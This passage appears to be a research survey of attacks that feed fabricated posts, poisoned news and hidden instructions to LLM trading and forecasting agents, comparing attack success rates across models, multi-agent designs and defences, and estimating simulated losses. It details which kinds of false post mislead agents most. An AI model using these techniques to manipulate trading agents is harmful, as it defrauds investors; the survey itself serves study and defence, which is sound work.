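| Type of post | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False facts | 100% | 93% | 43% |
| Vague sentiment | 53% | 33% | 40% |
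| Fake indicators | 20% | 0% | 60% |
| Agreeing sources | 53% | 0% | 40% |
| Average of all runs | 65.3% | 44.0% | 45.0% |

The fake indicators and the agreeing sources never misled GPT-4o. The researchers explain that it could compare these posts with the real indicators it had received. It could not check a report of an arrest this way, and false facts still changed 93% of its decisions.

GPT-5, which reasons at length before it answers, resisted false facts better but fake indicators worse. The report of an arrest never changed its decision on Apple and Microsoft, which it had planned not to trade. On the other three stocks, the report changed its decision between 33% and 100% of the time.

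The two larger models' averages are almost equal only when false facts are counted twice. If each technique counts once, the average is about 32% for GPT-4o and 46% for GPT-5. Neither comparison is precise, because each technique apart from false facts was tested with one post and five stocks, so a single stock can change a result by 20 percentage points. The figures do show that a more capable model is not automatically safe.

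In the main test and all of these tests, the researchers labelled the post as an attack and placed it after the genuine news. A real attacker wouldn't add such a label, so the researchers used the 12 strongest event posts to compare how four models responded to labelled posts and to unlabelled ones placed first in the news.

| Model | Labelled, after the other news | Unlabelled, first headline |
|---|---|---|
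| GPT-4o-mini | 34% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 46% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 appeared immune to the fabricated posts only when they were labelled. A safety test that labels its attacks can therefore make a cautious model look much safer than it is. The label may not explain the whole difference, because the unlabelled post also came first, where it may have received more attention. The researchers tested GPT-5 only with labelled posts, so its 45% result may understate the effect of a real attack. However, all of these comparisons used unusually strong posts.

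The researchers also tested the three newer models in the survey on four hoaxes that had moved real share prices. All three sold every time in response to an adapted版 of a false press release about the technology company Emulex, rewritten to name the stock in question. DeepSeek and Gemini also sold in at least 90% of cases in response to a tweet from a news agency's hacked account about explosions at the White House and a false report of an explosion at the Pentagon. Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 cases involving these two hoaxes and usually replied that the news needed confirmation.

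Gemini's answers show a problem with testing models on famous hoaxes. Gemini sold only 28% of the time when given the original White House tweet, which named Barack Obama. Most of its other replies mentioned the 2013 hack or called the news a hoax. When the researchers changed the name to "the President", Gemini sold 96% of the time. It had apparently recognised the old tweet from its training data instead of judging whether the claim was believable, and it could not recognise a new false claim in this way.

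These results cover current low-cost models but not the strongest ones. According to Wang and Saxena, the popular open-source agent TradingAgents now uses GPT-6 Sol by default, but they didn't test that model in either study.

### Does the publisher matter?

The arrest report stopped working without its reference to investigators, which suggests that a claim's source affects how agents respond to it. *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026), a study of forecasting systems, seems to contradict this. Lu and Zhang added fabricated articles to a collection of 17.4 million news articles and measured their effect on forecasts for 500 yes-or-no questions about real events. The questions came mostly from prediction markets, where people bet on such events.

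Their systems search the collection for 20 articles, rate each for relevance and summarise the best ones as bullet points. A language model then forecasts the probability of "yes" five times, and the system uses the middle forecast. The researchers tested two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Hermes-3-8B. They counted only forecasts that started on the opposite side of 50% from the attacker's answer, and an attack succeeded if it moved the probability across 50%.

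One false article flipped 56% of these forecasts, five flipped 74% and ten flipped 89%. Lu and Zhang also ran a control that the trading study lacked. Five balanced articles on the same topic flipped 30% of forecasts towards "yes", and running the system again flipped about 12%. The false content of the five articles therefore accounts for roughly 44 of the 74 percentage points. If trading agents react to neutral text in the same way, false content explains only part of the 61.7%.

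The models were poor forecasters even before the attack. With news, their Brier scores (the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better) were between 0.184 and 0.250. Giving every question a 15% chance of "yes" would have scored 0.127. Better forecasters might be harder to mislead, and Lu and Zhang acknowledge that larger models may be more sceptical.

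The researchers tested whether the source mattered by attributing the same five articles to three kinds of publisher: major news agencies, obscure websites and the outlets that appeared most often in the collection. The articles raised the forecast probability by 0.215, 0.212 and 0.214 respectively, so the publisher made almost no difference.

Wang and Saxena suggest that trading agents give weight to sources in a way that forecasters don't, but the two experiments also changed different things. The trading study removed a source from a claim of about 30 words that had almost no other support. The forecasting study changed only the label on an article of 350 to 500 words. The articles still quoted named officials and analysts and gave exact figures, so they kept most of their signs of credibility whatever the label said.

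The label may not have reached the final forecast, because the published prompts tell the model to turn each article into bullet points about its content but don't tell it to mention the publisher. A trading agent that calls a language model only once reads the whole post, including any source named in it.

The form of the answer probably matters as well. A small loss of credibility can change a trading decision from "sell" to "hold", which counts as a complete failure of the attack, but it might move a forecast probability by only a few points. This could make the effect look larger in the trading study, but it can't explain why the publisher's name had no measurable effect on the forecasts.

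The later tests on newer models also suggest that a named source isn't always necessary. The headline about a securities investigation gave no source, but it still made the three models sell in 77% to 100% of cases. Luna's responses showed more suspicion of the news agency's tweet than of this headline. The tweet was about explosions and the headline was about a company's accounts, so the difference could come from the subject or the source. Neither team has tested the same claim with the source in the text, with the source in a label, and with no source, which would separate these explanations.

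The two studies also differ on whether genuine news weakens an attack. In the forecasting study, the effect grew with the share of false articles among those the model kept. It averaged 0.39 when that share was at least three-quarters, compared with 0.215 over all questions. In the trading study, 240 extra headlines made no difference. But the forecasters' genuine articles were about the question itself, while the trading agent's extra headlines were about the market in general. Genuine reporting on the same company might therefore protect a trading agent, even though general news did not.

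That protection depends on how the system selects articles. The false articles scored an average of 5.8 out of 6 for relevance, against 3.4 for genuine ones, because the attacker had written them to fit the question. When Lu and Zhang made the filter stricter and told the model to be more sceptical, its forecasts improved on genuine news but became easier to manipulate. With the stricter filter, the system kept an average of 3.7 false articles out of at most five, compared with 4.1 out of at most ten with the looser filter.

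## How false posts spread through systems of several agents

In most of the tests so far, one language model read the news and chose the trade in a single step. Larger trading systems divide this work among several agents, so one agent may read a false post and another place the order. The agents in between may drop the claim, weaken it or repeat it.

### From analyst to order

*TradingAgents* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used system that imitates a trading firm. Four analyst agents study company accounts, news, social media and price patterns, and each writes a report. The social-media analyst can search Reddit and X. One researcher agent then argues for buying the stock, another argues against it, and a facilitator decides which has the better case. A trader agent proposes an order, and three risk agents (bold, neutral and cautious) discuss it before a fund-manager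 agent approves the final version.

A post on X directly affects only the social-media analyst, and the later agents work from that analyst's report. A false claim therefore has to survive several rewritings to change a trading order, which helps protect the victim. But agents that read only the report may not learn that the claim came from an unknown account.

The risk agents may not catch the claim either, because they check things like volatility and position size. Selling a few shares after a false report of an arrest might not break any risk limit.

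### A month of negative posts about Apple

*Contagion on the Trading Floor* (Sua, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured how far false posts changed the forecasts at each stage of such a system. The system tested had three analysts, one each for social media, news and company accounts. A coordinator combined their reports into a forecast, a risk controller checked the resulting trade, and an executor placed it. The agents used GPT-4o-mini and traded Apple shares in a backtest covering November 2021.

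The attacker used a language model to write plausible posts about Apple, all of them strongly negative. The researchers adjusted the number of posts until the poisoned share reached 15%, 30%, 45%, 60% or 75%. They calculated it as

poisoned share = average over all days of (attacker's posts read that day ÷ *k*)

where *k* is the number of posts the social-media analyst reads each day. If *k* were 20, a share of 15% would mean three false posts a day and a share of 75% would mean 15.

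Each agent's forecast is a number, higher if the agent is more optimistic about the stock. The belief shift is the average change in this number:

belief shift = (1 / *TN*) Σₜ Σᵢ ( *f*ᵢₜ with the attack − *f*ᵢₜ without it )

Here *T* is the number of decision days, *N* is the number of stocks (one in this case) and *f*ᵢₜ is the forecast for stock *i* on day *t*. If the attack lowered three daily forecasts by 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, the belief shift would be −0.63. The table gives averages over five runs. The single agent in the last row read all three kinds of information and chose the trade itself.

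| Poisoned share | 15% | 30% | 45% | 60% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social-media analyst | −0.78 | −1.08 | −1.20 | −1.29 | −1.41 |
| Coordinator | −0.41 | −0.54 | −0.54 | −0.64 | −0.59 |
| Single agent | −1.15 | −1.36 | −1.42 | −1.49 | −1.39 |

The coordinator's forecast shifted about half as far as the social-media analyst's, because the other two analysts gave it information that the attacker hadn't touched. The single agent had the same information but shifted more than twice as far as the coordinator. It shifted at least as far as the analyst who read only posts, except at the highest share of poisoned posts, where it shifted slightly less. Writing separate reports on news and accounts seems to have kept the many negative posts from outweighing those sources.

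Still, the coordinator's forecast shifted more than an equal average of the three analysts' forecasts would have. If only the social-media analyst's forecast had changed, that average would have shifted by a third as much, or −0.26 to −0.47. The coordinator's shift was larger at every proportion of poisoned posts, apparently because the coordinator gave the alarming report extra weight.

Each additional false post had less effect on the analyst. When false posts made up 15% of the total, the analyst's shift was more than half as large as when they made up 75%.

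These figures describe only what happens after the system has accepted the posts. Sua and colleagues deliberately didn't study how an attacker would get them accepted, because trading systems select posts in very different ways. For a company as widely discussed as Apple, even a share of 15% would be hard to reach. The researchers reply that some systems favour emotional posts, which could help an attacker. They didn't measure how many posts an attacker would need.

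The sample is also small. All five runs used the same stock and month, so they show how much the model's answers vary but not whether the results would be similar for another company. Sua and colleagues argue that more stocks or months would only make the estimates more precise. That seems too optimistic, because a small company may have no news on a given day, which would leave the coordinator with little to weigh against the false posts.

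### Random posts and a second model

In another test, the attacker chose at random whether each post would be positive or negative. With GPT-4o-mini, the analyst's belief shift was only +0.08 to +0.28, and returns changed little. Positive and negative posts largely cancelled out. The average belief shift also understates the disruption, because a rise of 0.5 one day and a fall of 0.5 the next average to zero.

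The shift that remained was small, but the coordinator's was larger than the analyst's at every poisoned share, reaching +0.36. Adding a coordinator therefore doesn't always weaken the effect of false posts.

The researchers repeated the experiments with Qwen2.5-7B. Negative posts had a stronger effect on it. The analyst's shift ranged from −1.16 to −1.69, the coordinator's from −0.55 to −0.87, and the single agent's from −1.46 to −1.90. The coordinator again shifted about half as far as the analyst.

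Random posts made Qwen's analyst more pessimistic, with shifts between −0.34 and −0.52, a fifth to a third of the shift under the negative campaign. Part of the negative posts' effect on Qwen may therefore come from adding artificial posts of any kind rather than from their claims.

### Redesigning the coordinator

Sua and colleagues then repeated the negative campaign with three other designs in place of the single coordinator. In the "wide" design, two coordinators read all the reports and exchanged views before another agent combined their forecasts. The bull-bear design also used two coordinators, but one looked only for reasons to buy and the other only for reasons to sell. In the triangulation design, three coordinators each compared a different pair of sources: accounts and social media, social media and news, or news and accounts. A final agent combined the three views, with instructions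 to reward agreement and give outliers less weight.

The table shows the range of shifts in the final forecast across the five poisoned shares. It includes a test of TradingAgents from the study's supplement.

| System | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | −1.15 to −1.49 | −1.46 to −1.90 |
| One coordinator | −0.41 to −0.64 | −0.55 to −0.87 |
| Wide | −0.28 to −0.50 | −0.63 to −0.94 |
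| Bull-bear | −0.40 to −0.59 | −0.29 to −0.41 |
| Triangulation | −0.31 to −0.41 | −0.25 to −0.34 |
| TradingAgents | −0.15 to −0.25 | Not tested |

Only triangulation clearly improved on the ordinary coordinator with both models. The wide design helped GPT-4o-mini but not Qwen.

By contrast, the bull-bear design's returns held up even though the false posts changed its forecasts. With GPT-4o-mini, its final forecast shifted about as far as the ordinary coordinator's. Sua and colleagues count the design as robust mainly because of its returns.

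In that design, the bull specialist's forecast shifted by at most −0.22 and the bear's by at most −0.09, yet the combined forecast shifted by up to −0.59. This may be because the attack changed how much weight each specialist received. For example, if the bull forecasts +2 and the bear −1, equal weights give a combined forecast of +0.5. If the false posts make the bear's case more convincing and its weight rises to two thirds, the combined forecast falls to 0, although neither specialist's forecast has changed.

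Triangulation seems to have worked mostly because it included a coordinator that didn't depend on social media. With GPT-4o-mini, that coordinator, which compared news with accounts, shifted by −0.04 at most, while the two that used social media shifted by −0.37 to −0.76. A plain average of the three would have shifted by −0.31 to −0.47, close to the actual result, so the instruction about outliers added little, contrary to what the designers intended.

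That instruction could even backfire, because two of the three coordinators use the social-media report. A campaign of false posts can make those two agree and make the unaffected one look like the outlier.

TradingAgents had the smallest shift, and it shrank as the poisoned share rose. The researchers attribute this to partial cancellation when the system combined its agents' outputs. Its fourth analyst, which studies prices, also dilutes the social-media report.

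### Summaries and debates

Wang and Saxena sent their fabricated posts through three arrangements of agents, all ending with the same trader agent:

- In the chain, a news analyst reports to a risk evaluator, who reports to the trader.
- With a central aggregator, three analysts study fundamentals, technical indicators and sentiment. The aggregator combines their findings for the trader.
- In the debate, three analysts give their views, discuss them for two rounds, and pass the whole record to the trader.

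The tests used eight stocks and one post for each of the five techniques, with five runs of every combination. Here the ASR is the share of runs in which the choice to buy, sell or hold differed from the choice the single agent made without an attack.

| Type of post | Single agent | Chain | Central aggregator | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False facts | 100% | 12% | 12% | 100% |
| Vague sentiment | 38% | 3% | 0% | 20% |
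| One-sided evidence | 62% | 47% | 20% | 88% |
| Fake indicators | 88% | 28% | 3% | 78% |
| Agreeing sources | 88% | 53% | 10% | 88% |
| **Average** | **75%** | **28%** | **9%** | **74%** |

The researchers also compared each arrangement with its own decisions on clean news. This raised the average to 31% for the chain, 10% for the central aggregator and 84% for the debate. On that measure, the debate was no safer than the single agent and may have been worse.

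Words from the post appeared in an intermediate agent's output in every run, in all three arrangements. The central aggregator made a difference by comparing the false claim with the other analysts' findings and the real indicators, then passing on a cautious summary rather than removing the claim. The trader saw the claim but didn't act on it. A cautious summary probably works much like calling a claim unconfirmed, which weakened the posts in the earlier wording tests.

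In the debate, the analysts repeated the claim to one another until they seemed to agree. The trader then treated their agreement as evidence, although it came from a single post. Wang and Saxena also added a false statement that analysts were unanimous. On six stocks, this raised the ASR from 83% to 100% for the single agent but only from 97% to 100% for the debate, where it was already close to the maximum.

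Debate itself may not have been the cause. The trader received a summary from the aggregator, but after a debate it received the full record, including every repetition of the claim. A test in which an agent summarises the debate for the trader would separate the effect of debate from the effect of seeing the full record. TradingAgents works roughly this way, and its researcher agents argue opposite sides instead of seeking agreement, which may be why it resisted the negative posts about Apple.

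The 9% for the central aggregator comes from one post per technique, and the 12% for false facts could mean that the post worked on one stock in eight. The system's caution is also hard to judge, because it chose to trade only one of the eight stocks when the news was clean. A system that never traded would have made seven of the same eight decisions and resisted every attack. Wang and Saxena didn't test whether the aggregator would let the trader act on an equally dramatic report that was true, so the low rate could reflect good judgement or a general reluctance to act on surprising news. The extra calls to a language model also take time, and a trader may lose the benefit of genuine news while waiting.

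### Several readers of the same feed

Suppose a false post shifts the forecast of every agent that reads it by *δ*. If *m* out of *n* agents read the post and the system averages their forecasts equally, the result shifts by

*mδ* / *n*

In the Apple test, one of the three analysts read the posts, so averaging would have cut the shift to a third. If all three had read them, averaging would not have reduced it. Adding agents reduces the shift only if they use information that the attacker can't reach. In Wang and Saxena's tests, the three analysts who reported to the aggregator all worked from the same feed, so the aggregator's protection must have come mainly from checking and summarising.

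Using a different language model for each agent helps less than it might seem to. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, asked seven models to trade in 64 invented situations and measured how often they strayed in the same direction from a simple response to the price. For *n* models with an average correlation *ρ* between their deviations, the variance of the average deviation is

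(1 − *ρ*)*σ*² / *n* + *ρσ*²

where *σ*² is the variance for one model. The first term shrinks as *n* grows, but the second doesn't. In their data *σ*² was 0.021 and the second term 0.010, so averaging any number of models could remove only about half of the variance. Three models would remove about a third. More capable models also had more similar deviations, which weakens the case for adding a second strong model as a check on the first.

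Ross and colleagues then gave every trader in a simulated market eight comments claiming that the stock's stated fair value was 25% to 30% too high. With neutral comments, all the orders from the three models pushed the price in the right direction. With the false ones, the proportion fell to 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The traders were not parts of one system, but the same problem would affect a team of agents that all read the comments. The false comments also told the agents to use the lower value, so the result reflects both false information and instructions.

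### Votes and revised reports

Some systems let the agents vote. Na, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, compared a majority vote with three other ways of combining a market analyst, a social-media analyst and a news analyst. Their tests covered Bitcoin and four large technology-related stocks over 61 trading days in early 2026. They used GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-235B, and paired each with a smaller model for the analysts.

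The data-poisoning test replaced 10% of the news articles with false ones favouring buying or selling. The social-media attack hid instructions in posts instead of making false claims, so the news test is closer to an attack using fabricated posts. The attack success rate (ASR) here is the share of days on which the attack changed the system's decision to the one the attacker wanted, counting only days when the system would otherwise have decided something else.

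| Model and attacker's choice | Majority vote | Revision after reading other reports | Chain | Central decision agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, sell | 0.7% | 1.7% | 5.2% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4.1, buy | 44.2% | 14.2% | 41.6% | 23.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, sell | 4.1% | 29.0% | 23.2% | 16.7% |
| Qwen3-235B, buy | 43.4% | 85.4% | 77.6% | 66.7% |

No arrangement of agents was safest in every case, and Na and colleagues conclude that none is inherently robust. With GPT-4.1, majority voting protected best against a false reason to sell but worst against a false reason to buy.

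Majority voting explains the reversal. If one analyst votes to buy and two vote to hold, the system holds, but it buys if false news changes one of the "hold" votes to "buy". On 44.6% of the days that counted, at least one unaffected analyst was already voting to buy, which is close to the 44.2% success rate. The system chose to sell only once in 305 decisions on clean data, so votes to sell were apparently much rarer, and a single false one seldom produced a majority. When the attacker corrupted two of the three analysts, the success rate for buying rose to 68.7%.

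Letting analysts revise their reports also had mixed effects. GPT-4.1 best resisted false reasons to buy when analysts could revise. With Qwen, though, false reasons to sell worked on 29.0% of days after revision, compared with 16.7% for a central decision agent. The researchers suggest that the other analysts repeated the false claim in their own reports, as in Wang and Saxena's debate.

Na and colleagues tried to summarise the effect of structure in a score. A vote scores 0, and any other system scores 1 / (1 + *k*), where *k* is the number of extra stages that combine or revise reports before the decision. A central agent therefore scores 1, a chain 0.5 and a system with revision 0.33. A higher score should mean that more of the attack survives. The four arrangements roughly followed this order when results were averaged over all three attacks, but the correlation across the 240 individual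 results was only 0.18. The score assumes that each stage weakens a claim and that a vote always discards it, and neither assumption holds in the table.

Small differences in these rates mean little. The rate for GPT-4.1 typically varied by about four percentage points between repeated attacks, which is enough to explain the gap between 5.2% and 5.6%. Qwen already chose to buy on most days, so its last row is based on only 45 to 106 cases per arrangement. The researchers repeated the attacks but not the clean runs, so some decisions counted as successes may have changed anyway.

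When attacks favoured buying, all four multi-agent arrangements had a lower average ASR than a single agent. With GPT-4.1, the single agent's ASR was 70.2%, compared with 29.1% to 48.1% for the multi-agent systems. With Qwen, it was 87.9%, compared with 60.1% to 82.2%. These averages include an attack that rewrote an agent's instructions, which an ordinary social-media user couldn't do.

In a fuller system modelled on TradingAgents, raising the share of false news from 10% to 40% increased the attack's success rate for buying from 19.1% to 28.4%. Raising it to 80% added only 2.2 points, a diminishing effect similar to that of negative posts about Apple. An attacker who could insert text into the risk manager's input succeeded more than 95% of the time, because that agent decided last and nothing checked its decision.

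### Limiting what text can do

A designer can also limit how much any text can change a trade, whatever the agents conclude from it. *Track or Follow?* (Feng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on this principle, which chooses about 20 of the 100 most heavily traded shares in the S&P 500 each week. Its agents answer fixed questions with probabilities and don't exchange messages, so one agent can't pass a persuasive false story to another. Ordinary code sets the size of every position.

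The code first scores each share using prices, company accounts and economic data, which the researchers treat as trusted. It then adds a score from news and policy texts:

final score = trusted score + text score, with the text score kept between −*κ* and +*κ*

The limit *κ* is twice the standard deviation of the trusted scores that week. The code also checks each share's rank on trusted data alone. News can bring a share into the portfolio only if the share ranks in the top 30, and it can remove a top-10 share only if there is also a serious official filing or an unusual price move. Many false posts praising the share ranked 45th therefore can't make the system buy it, but one false report might make it buy the share ranked 25th.

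Every attack stayed within these limits, which were proved to hold for any language model as long as the attacker can't alter prices. Planted facts still moved shares in 22.5% of the attacked cases, where a case is one share in one week, and planted press releases moved them in 31.5%.

Dividing the reading into smaller tasks didn't help. Attacks succeeded 10.5% of the time when the model judged each news item separately and 0.1% of the time when it read all of a share's items together. However, separate judgements make an attack easier to investigate, because the system records how much each item contributed to a trade. Those records identified the planted item in 88% of successful attacks.

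A limit on text could also make a system miss useful news. This probably did little harm here, because Feng and colleagues found no sign that the text improved the weekly ranking beyond what prices, accounts and economic data already provided. Missing news would do more harm to a fund that trades within minutes of an announcement.

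## Simulated financial losses

A flipped forecast loses money only if the victim trades on it and the price then moves against the trade. To estimate the loss, researchers run a backtest with and without the attacker's text and compare the results.

### How a false forecast loses money

Xie and colleagues used a simple trading rule. Each day, the investor divides all their money equally among the stocks that the model predicts will rise, then sells them a day later regardless of price. The investor doesn't buy stocks that the model predicts will fall, but never bets against them either.

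Suppose an investor splits a $12,000 portfolio equally among the ten stocks that the model expects to rise, putting $1,200 into each. If an attacker makes the model predict a rise for an eleventh stock that it had correctly expected to fall, the investor instead puts about $1,091 into each of eleven stocks. A 2% fall in the eleventh stock then costs the investor about $22.

The attack also takes money away from the other ten stocks. If they rise by 1%, the investor would have made $120 without the attack. With it, the ten smaller holdings gain $109 and the eleventh loses $22, which leaves a profit of $87. The attack has therefore cost $33. In general, a false purchase changes the day's return by

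(*r*ₑ − *r*) / (*n* + 1)

where *n* is the number of stocks the investor would have bought anyway, *r* is their average return and *r*ₑ is the return on the extra stock.

A false forecast of a fall makes the investor miss a stock that then rises. Suppose nine of the ten stocks rise by 1% and the tenth by 3%. The investor makes $144 with all ten but only $120 without the tenth. If the tenth stock had risen by less than the others, the investor would have earned more without it, so flipping a correct forecast can also increase the victim's profit.

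The loss also depends on how many stocks the investor buys. If the model wrongly predicts that one stock will rise and expects no others to rise, the investor would put the whole $12,000 into that stock, and a 2% fall would cost $240.

### The result for StockNet

Xie and colleagues simulated an investor who started with $10,000 and traded on StockNet's predictions. Without an attack, the portfolio ended at $7,500. When the attacker added copies of tweets with one word replaced, it ended at $4,300.

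The researchers call the difference an additional loss of 32%, meaning 32% of the starting capital, or $3,200. The attack cost the portfolio 43% of the $7,500 that would otherwise have remained. Elsewhere the paper gives a range of 23% to 32%, and the lower figure probably refers to deleting a word. Replacing a word also did more damage than deleting one when FinGRU or FinLSTM chose the trades.

The strategy lost a quarter of its money even without an attack, so few investors would have kept using it. A model can lose money even if most of its predictions are right. If 55% of its purchases gain 1% and the other 45% lose 1.5%, it loses an average of 0.125% per purchase. Xie and colleagues don't report how accurate their trained StockNet was before the attack, so the strategy's losses could come from poor forecasts, a falling market or a few large mistakes.

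The attack targeted only correct forecasts, so it added new errors without correcting any of StockNet's own. By the earlier calculation for a model that is right 60% of the time, attacking every forecast would reduce accuracy by a third as much. If the average daily loss caused by the attack also fell to a third, the portfolio would have ended at about 62% of its starting value instead of 43%.

The length of the simulation is unclear. The paper describes it as about two years, but the test set contains only 13% of the cases, from seven separate periods. If the cases are spread evenly over time, the test periods cover about 66 trading days. On that assumption, the investor would have lost an average of 0.4% a day without the attack and 1.3% a day with it, which are very large losses for a portfolio of big companies.

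The dataset leaves out small price moves, which may partly explain this. If the simulation used the same filtered cases, a typical trade would gain or lose more, so a flipped forecast would typically cost more.

Xie and colleagues do not mention trading costs when describing their profit calculation, but these would be substantial because the investor sells everything each day. If buying and selling a stock cost 0.1% of its value, 66 days of trading would reduce the final portfolios from 75% to about 70% and from 43% to about 40%. Over two full years of daily trading, the same costs would take about 40% of the money even if prices never moved. Costs would reduce both portfolios by nearly the same proportion, so leaving them out overstates the strategy's returns more than it overstates the attack's effect.

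The simulation did not include a run with randomly altered tweets, so it can't show how much of the $3,200 loss depended on choosing the tweet and word carefully.

### Losses in other studies

Later studies report smaller losses, and some attacks left the victim with more money. The table compares their main results. "Points" means percentage points.

| Study and attack | Horizon and assets | Baseline | Effect on the victim |
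|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, one word replaced | Seven test periods, 88 stocks | 25% loss | 32 points of starting capital lost |
| Rizvani and colleagues, disguised or hidden text in headlines | 14 months, ten stocks | Same system with clean headlines | Up to 17.7 points of annual return lost |
| Sua and colleagues, negative posts, standard system | One month, Apple | Same system with clean posts | 0.6 to 4.4 points lost |
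| Sua and colleagues, negative posts, single agent | One month, Apple | Same agent with clean posts | 5.2 to 6.2 points lost |
| Na and colleagues, false news favouring purchases | Three months, Bitcoin and four stocks | 4.6 to 12.3 points above buy-and-hold | 3.2 to 12.0 points lost |
| Wang and Saxena, repeated bullish posts | Two months, six stocks | Same agent with clean news | $1,309 gained on $10,000 |
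| Wang and Saxena, repeated bearish posts | Two months, six stocks | Same agent with clean news | $309 lost on $10,000 |

The rows can't be used to rank the attacks by severity because they cover different periods, victims and amounts of false text. Multiplying a one-month loss by twelve to compare it with an annual loss would assume that the attack did the same damage every month.

Rizvani and colleagues' figure of 17.7 points is a maximum, so it is weak evidence of a typical loss. The earlier doubts about that study's trading results also apply to this figure.

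### A month of Apple trading

Sua and colleagues measured how much a month of negative posts about Apple changed each trading system's return. The table shows the range across the five poisoned shares, in percentage points.

| System | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | −5.2 to −6.2 | −4.5 to −5.2 |
| One coordinator | −0.6 to −4.4 | −1.5 to −6.1 |
| Wide | −0.3 to −2.4 | −1.5 to −2.1 |
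| Bull-bear | −0.1 to −1.3 | +0.4 to −0.9 |
| Triangulation | +0.1 to −1.1 | +0.2 to −0.8 |
| TradingAgents | −1.7 to −2.1 | Not tested |

TradingAgents lost more than the bull-bear and triangulation designs, even though its final forecast shifted the least. A small shift can cancel a purchase if the forecast was already close to the threshold for buying, while a larger shift in a confident forecast may not change the decision.

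Posts that were positive or negative at random provide a rough check on these numbers. With one coordinator, they raised the return by 0.9 to 2.3 points with GPT-4o-mini and by 0.5 to 2.4 points with Qwen. There is no obvious reason for random posts to help a trader, so almost any disturbance to the text may have been able to change returns by about two points that month. The single agent's losses are much larger than that, but those of the three most resistant designs are not.

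The simulated loss also depends on the month chosen. Apple's share price rose by about 10% in November 2021, so a system that sold its shares or bought fewer missed a gain. In a month when the price fell, the same negative posts might have saved the victim money. Sua and colleagues acknowledge that results could differ in a long bear market.

They also report changes in the Sharpe ratio, which they calculate from daily returns as

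Sharpe ratio = √252 × average daily return ÷ standard deviation of daily returns

The factor √252, about 15.9, converts the result to an annual figure because a year has about 252 trading days. An average daily return of 0.1% with a standard deviation of 1% gives an annual Sharpe ratio of about 1.6.

One month isn't long enough to estimate this ratio well. With 21 daily returns, its standard error is about √(252 ÷ 21), or 3.5, so a strategy with a true ratio of 1.6 could show a ratio from −5 to 8. The negative posts lowered the ratio by as much as 6.2 for the standard system and 8.7 for the single agent, both with GPT-4o-mini. These differences may be more precise than the separate ratios, because the attacked and clean runs used the same prices.

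The Sharpe ratio can be misleading. When false posts made up 15% of what TradingAgents' analyst read, the system's return fell by 2.1 points but its Sharpe ratio rose by 7.8. The researchers explain that the system took less risk under attack, so its daily returns varied less. They don't interpret the higher ratio as a benefit, and they advise against relying on the absolute ratios from such a short test.

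### When a changed decision costs nothing

An attack can change an agent's decision without changing what it owns, as when an agent without shares decides to sell. Na and colleagues measured how much money the changed decisions cost. They started with $100,000, replaced one day's decision with the decision made under attack, and recalculated the portfolio's final value.

False news raised the final value by an average of $4 per attempt, and hidden instructions in social-media posts lowered it by $30. An attack on the risk manager's input changed 97.2% of decisions but cost an average of only $43. For all three attacks, the median effect of a successful attempt was zero, so a high success rate is a poor guide to the money lost.

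A sustained attack did more damage in tests that compared four arrangements of GPT-4.1 agents with buy-and-hold (buying an asset at the start and keeping it). With clean data, all four beat buy-and-hold. False news that favoured buying removed much of that advantage.

| How the system decides | Advantage with clean data | Advantage under attack | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | +12.27 points | +0.27 points | −12.01 |
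| Revision after reading other reports | +6.31 points | +3.10 points | −3.20 |
| Central decision agent | +5.37 points | +1.37 points | −4.00 |
| Chain | +4.62 points | −0.40 points | −5.02 |

A trader who neither borrows nor bets on falling prices can beat buy-and-hold only by staying out of the market during some of the falls. False reasons to buy keep such a trader in the market, so its return approaches that of buy-and-hold and its advantage shrinks toward zero. This would explain why the majority vote, which had the largest advantage, also lost the most. Its 12-point loss is measured against its result without the attack and doesn't mean that it lost 12% of its money.

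The advantages on clean data may be partly luck, because they come from five assets over 61 trading days. The simulation also leaves out trading costs and slippage, the difference between an order's expected and actual price. Including these would increase the losses from an attack that causes frequent trading.

### False good news in a rising market

Wang and Saxena tested repeated false posts on six stocks over two months. Each simulated account had $10,000 and could borrow another $10,000. The agent used information available at one day's close and traded at the next available opening price. The bullish posts claimed that several sources agreed on reasons to buy, while the bearish posts reported a chief executive's arrest. The table shows how the posts changed each account's final value and maximum drawdown, the largest fall from an earlier peak.

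| Stock | Bullish: final value | Bullish: drawdown | Bearish: final value | Bearish: drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | −$698 | +15.4 points | +$45 | −1.5 points |
| Microsoft | +$503 | +16.7 points | $0 | 0 |
| Google | +$668 | +6.5 points | −$783 | −4.5 points |
| Meta | +$823 | +3.4 points | +$353 | −5.6 points |
| Micron | +$4,904 | +4.6 points | −$799 | −8.1 points |
| Devon Energy | +$1,654 | +0.7 points | −$670 | −4.7 points |
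| **Average** | **+$1,309** | **+7.9 points** | **−$309** | **−4.1 points** |

The bullish posts left the victim $1,309 better off on average, but Micron accounts for most of that gain. The median is $746, and the average without Micron is $590. Across the six stocks, the standard errors are about $780 for the bullish average and $200 for the bearish one, so neither average is clearly different from zero.

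The bullish posts still harmed the investor by adding risk. Each one led the agent to hold about $16,000 to $17,000 of a stock, so a 10% price fall would have cost at least $1,600, or 16% of the investor's own money. The Microsoft account ended $503 ahead, but its maximum drawdown increased by 16.7 points. The bearish posts cost the investor money on average but reduced the drawdown, because they kept the agent out of the market.

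A single bullish post increased the final value by an average of $30, and a single bearish post increased it by $125. Wang and Saxena attribute these small changes to ordinary price movements, which outweighed the effect of one forced trade.

Whether a trade based on a false report loses money depends on the later price. Even people acting on genuine news can lose money, as about 45% of the bettors did in the front-page experiment that Zhang and Zhang cite.

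### The victim's loss and the attacker's profit

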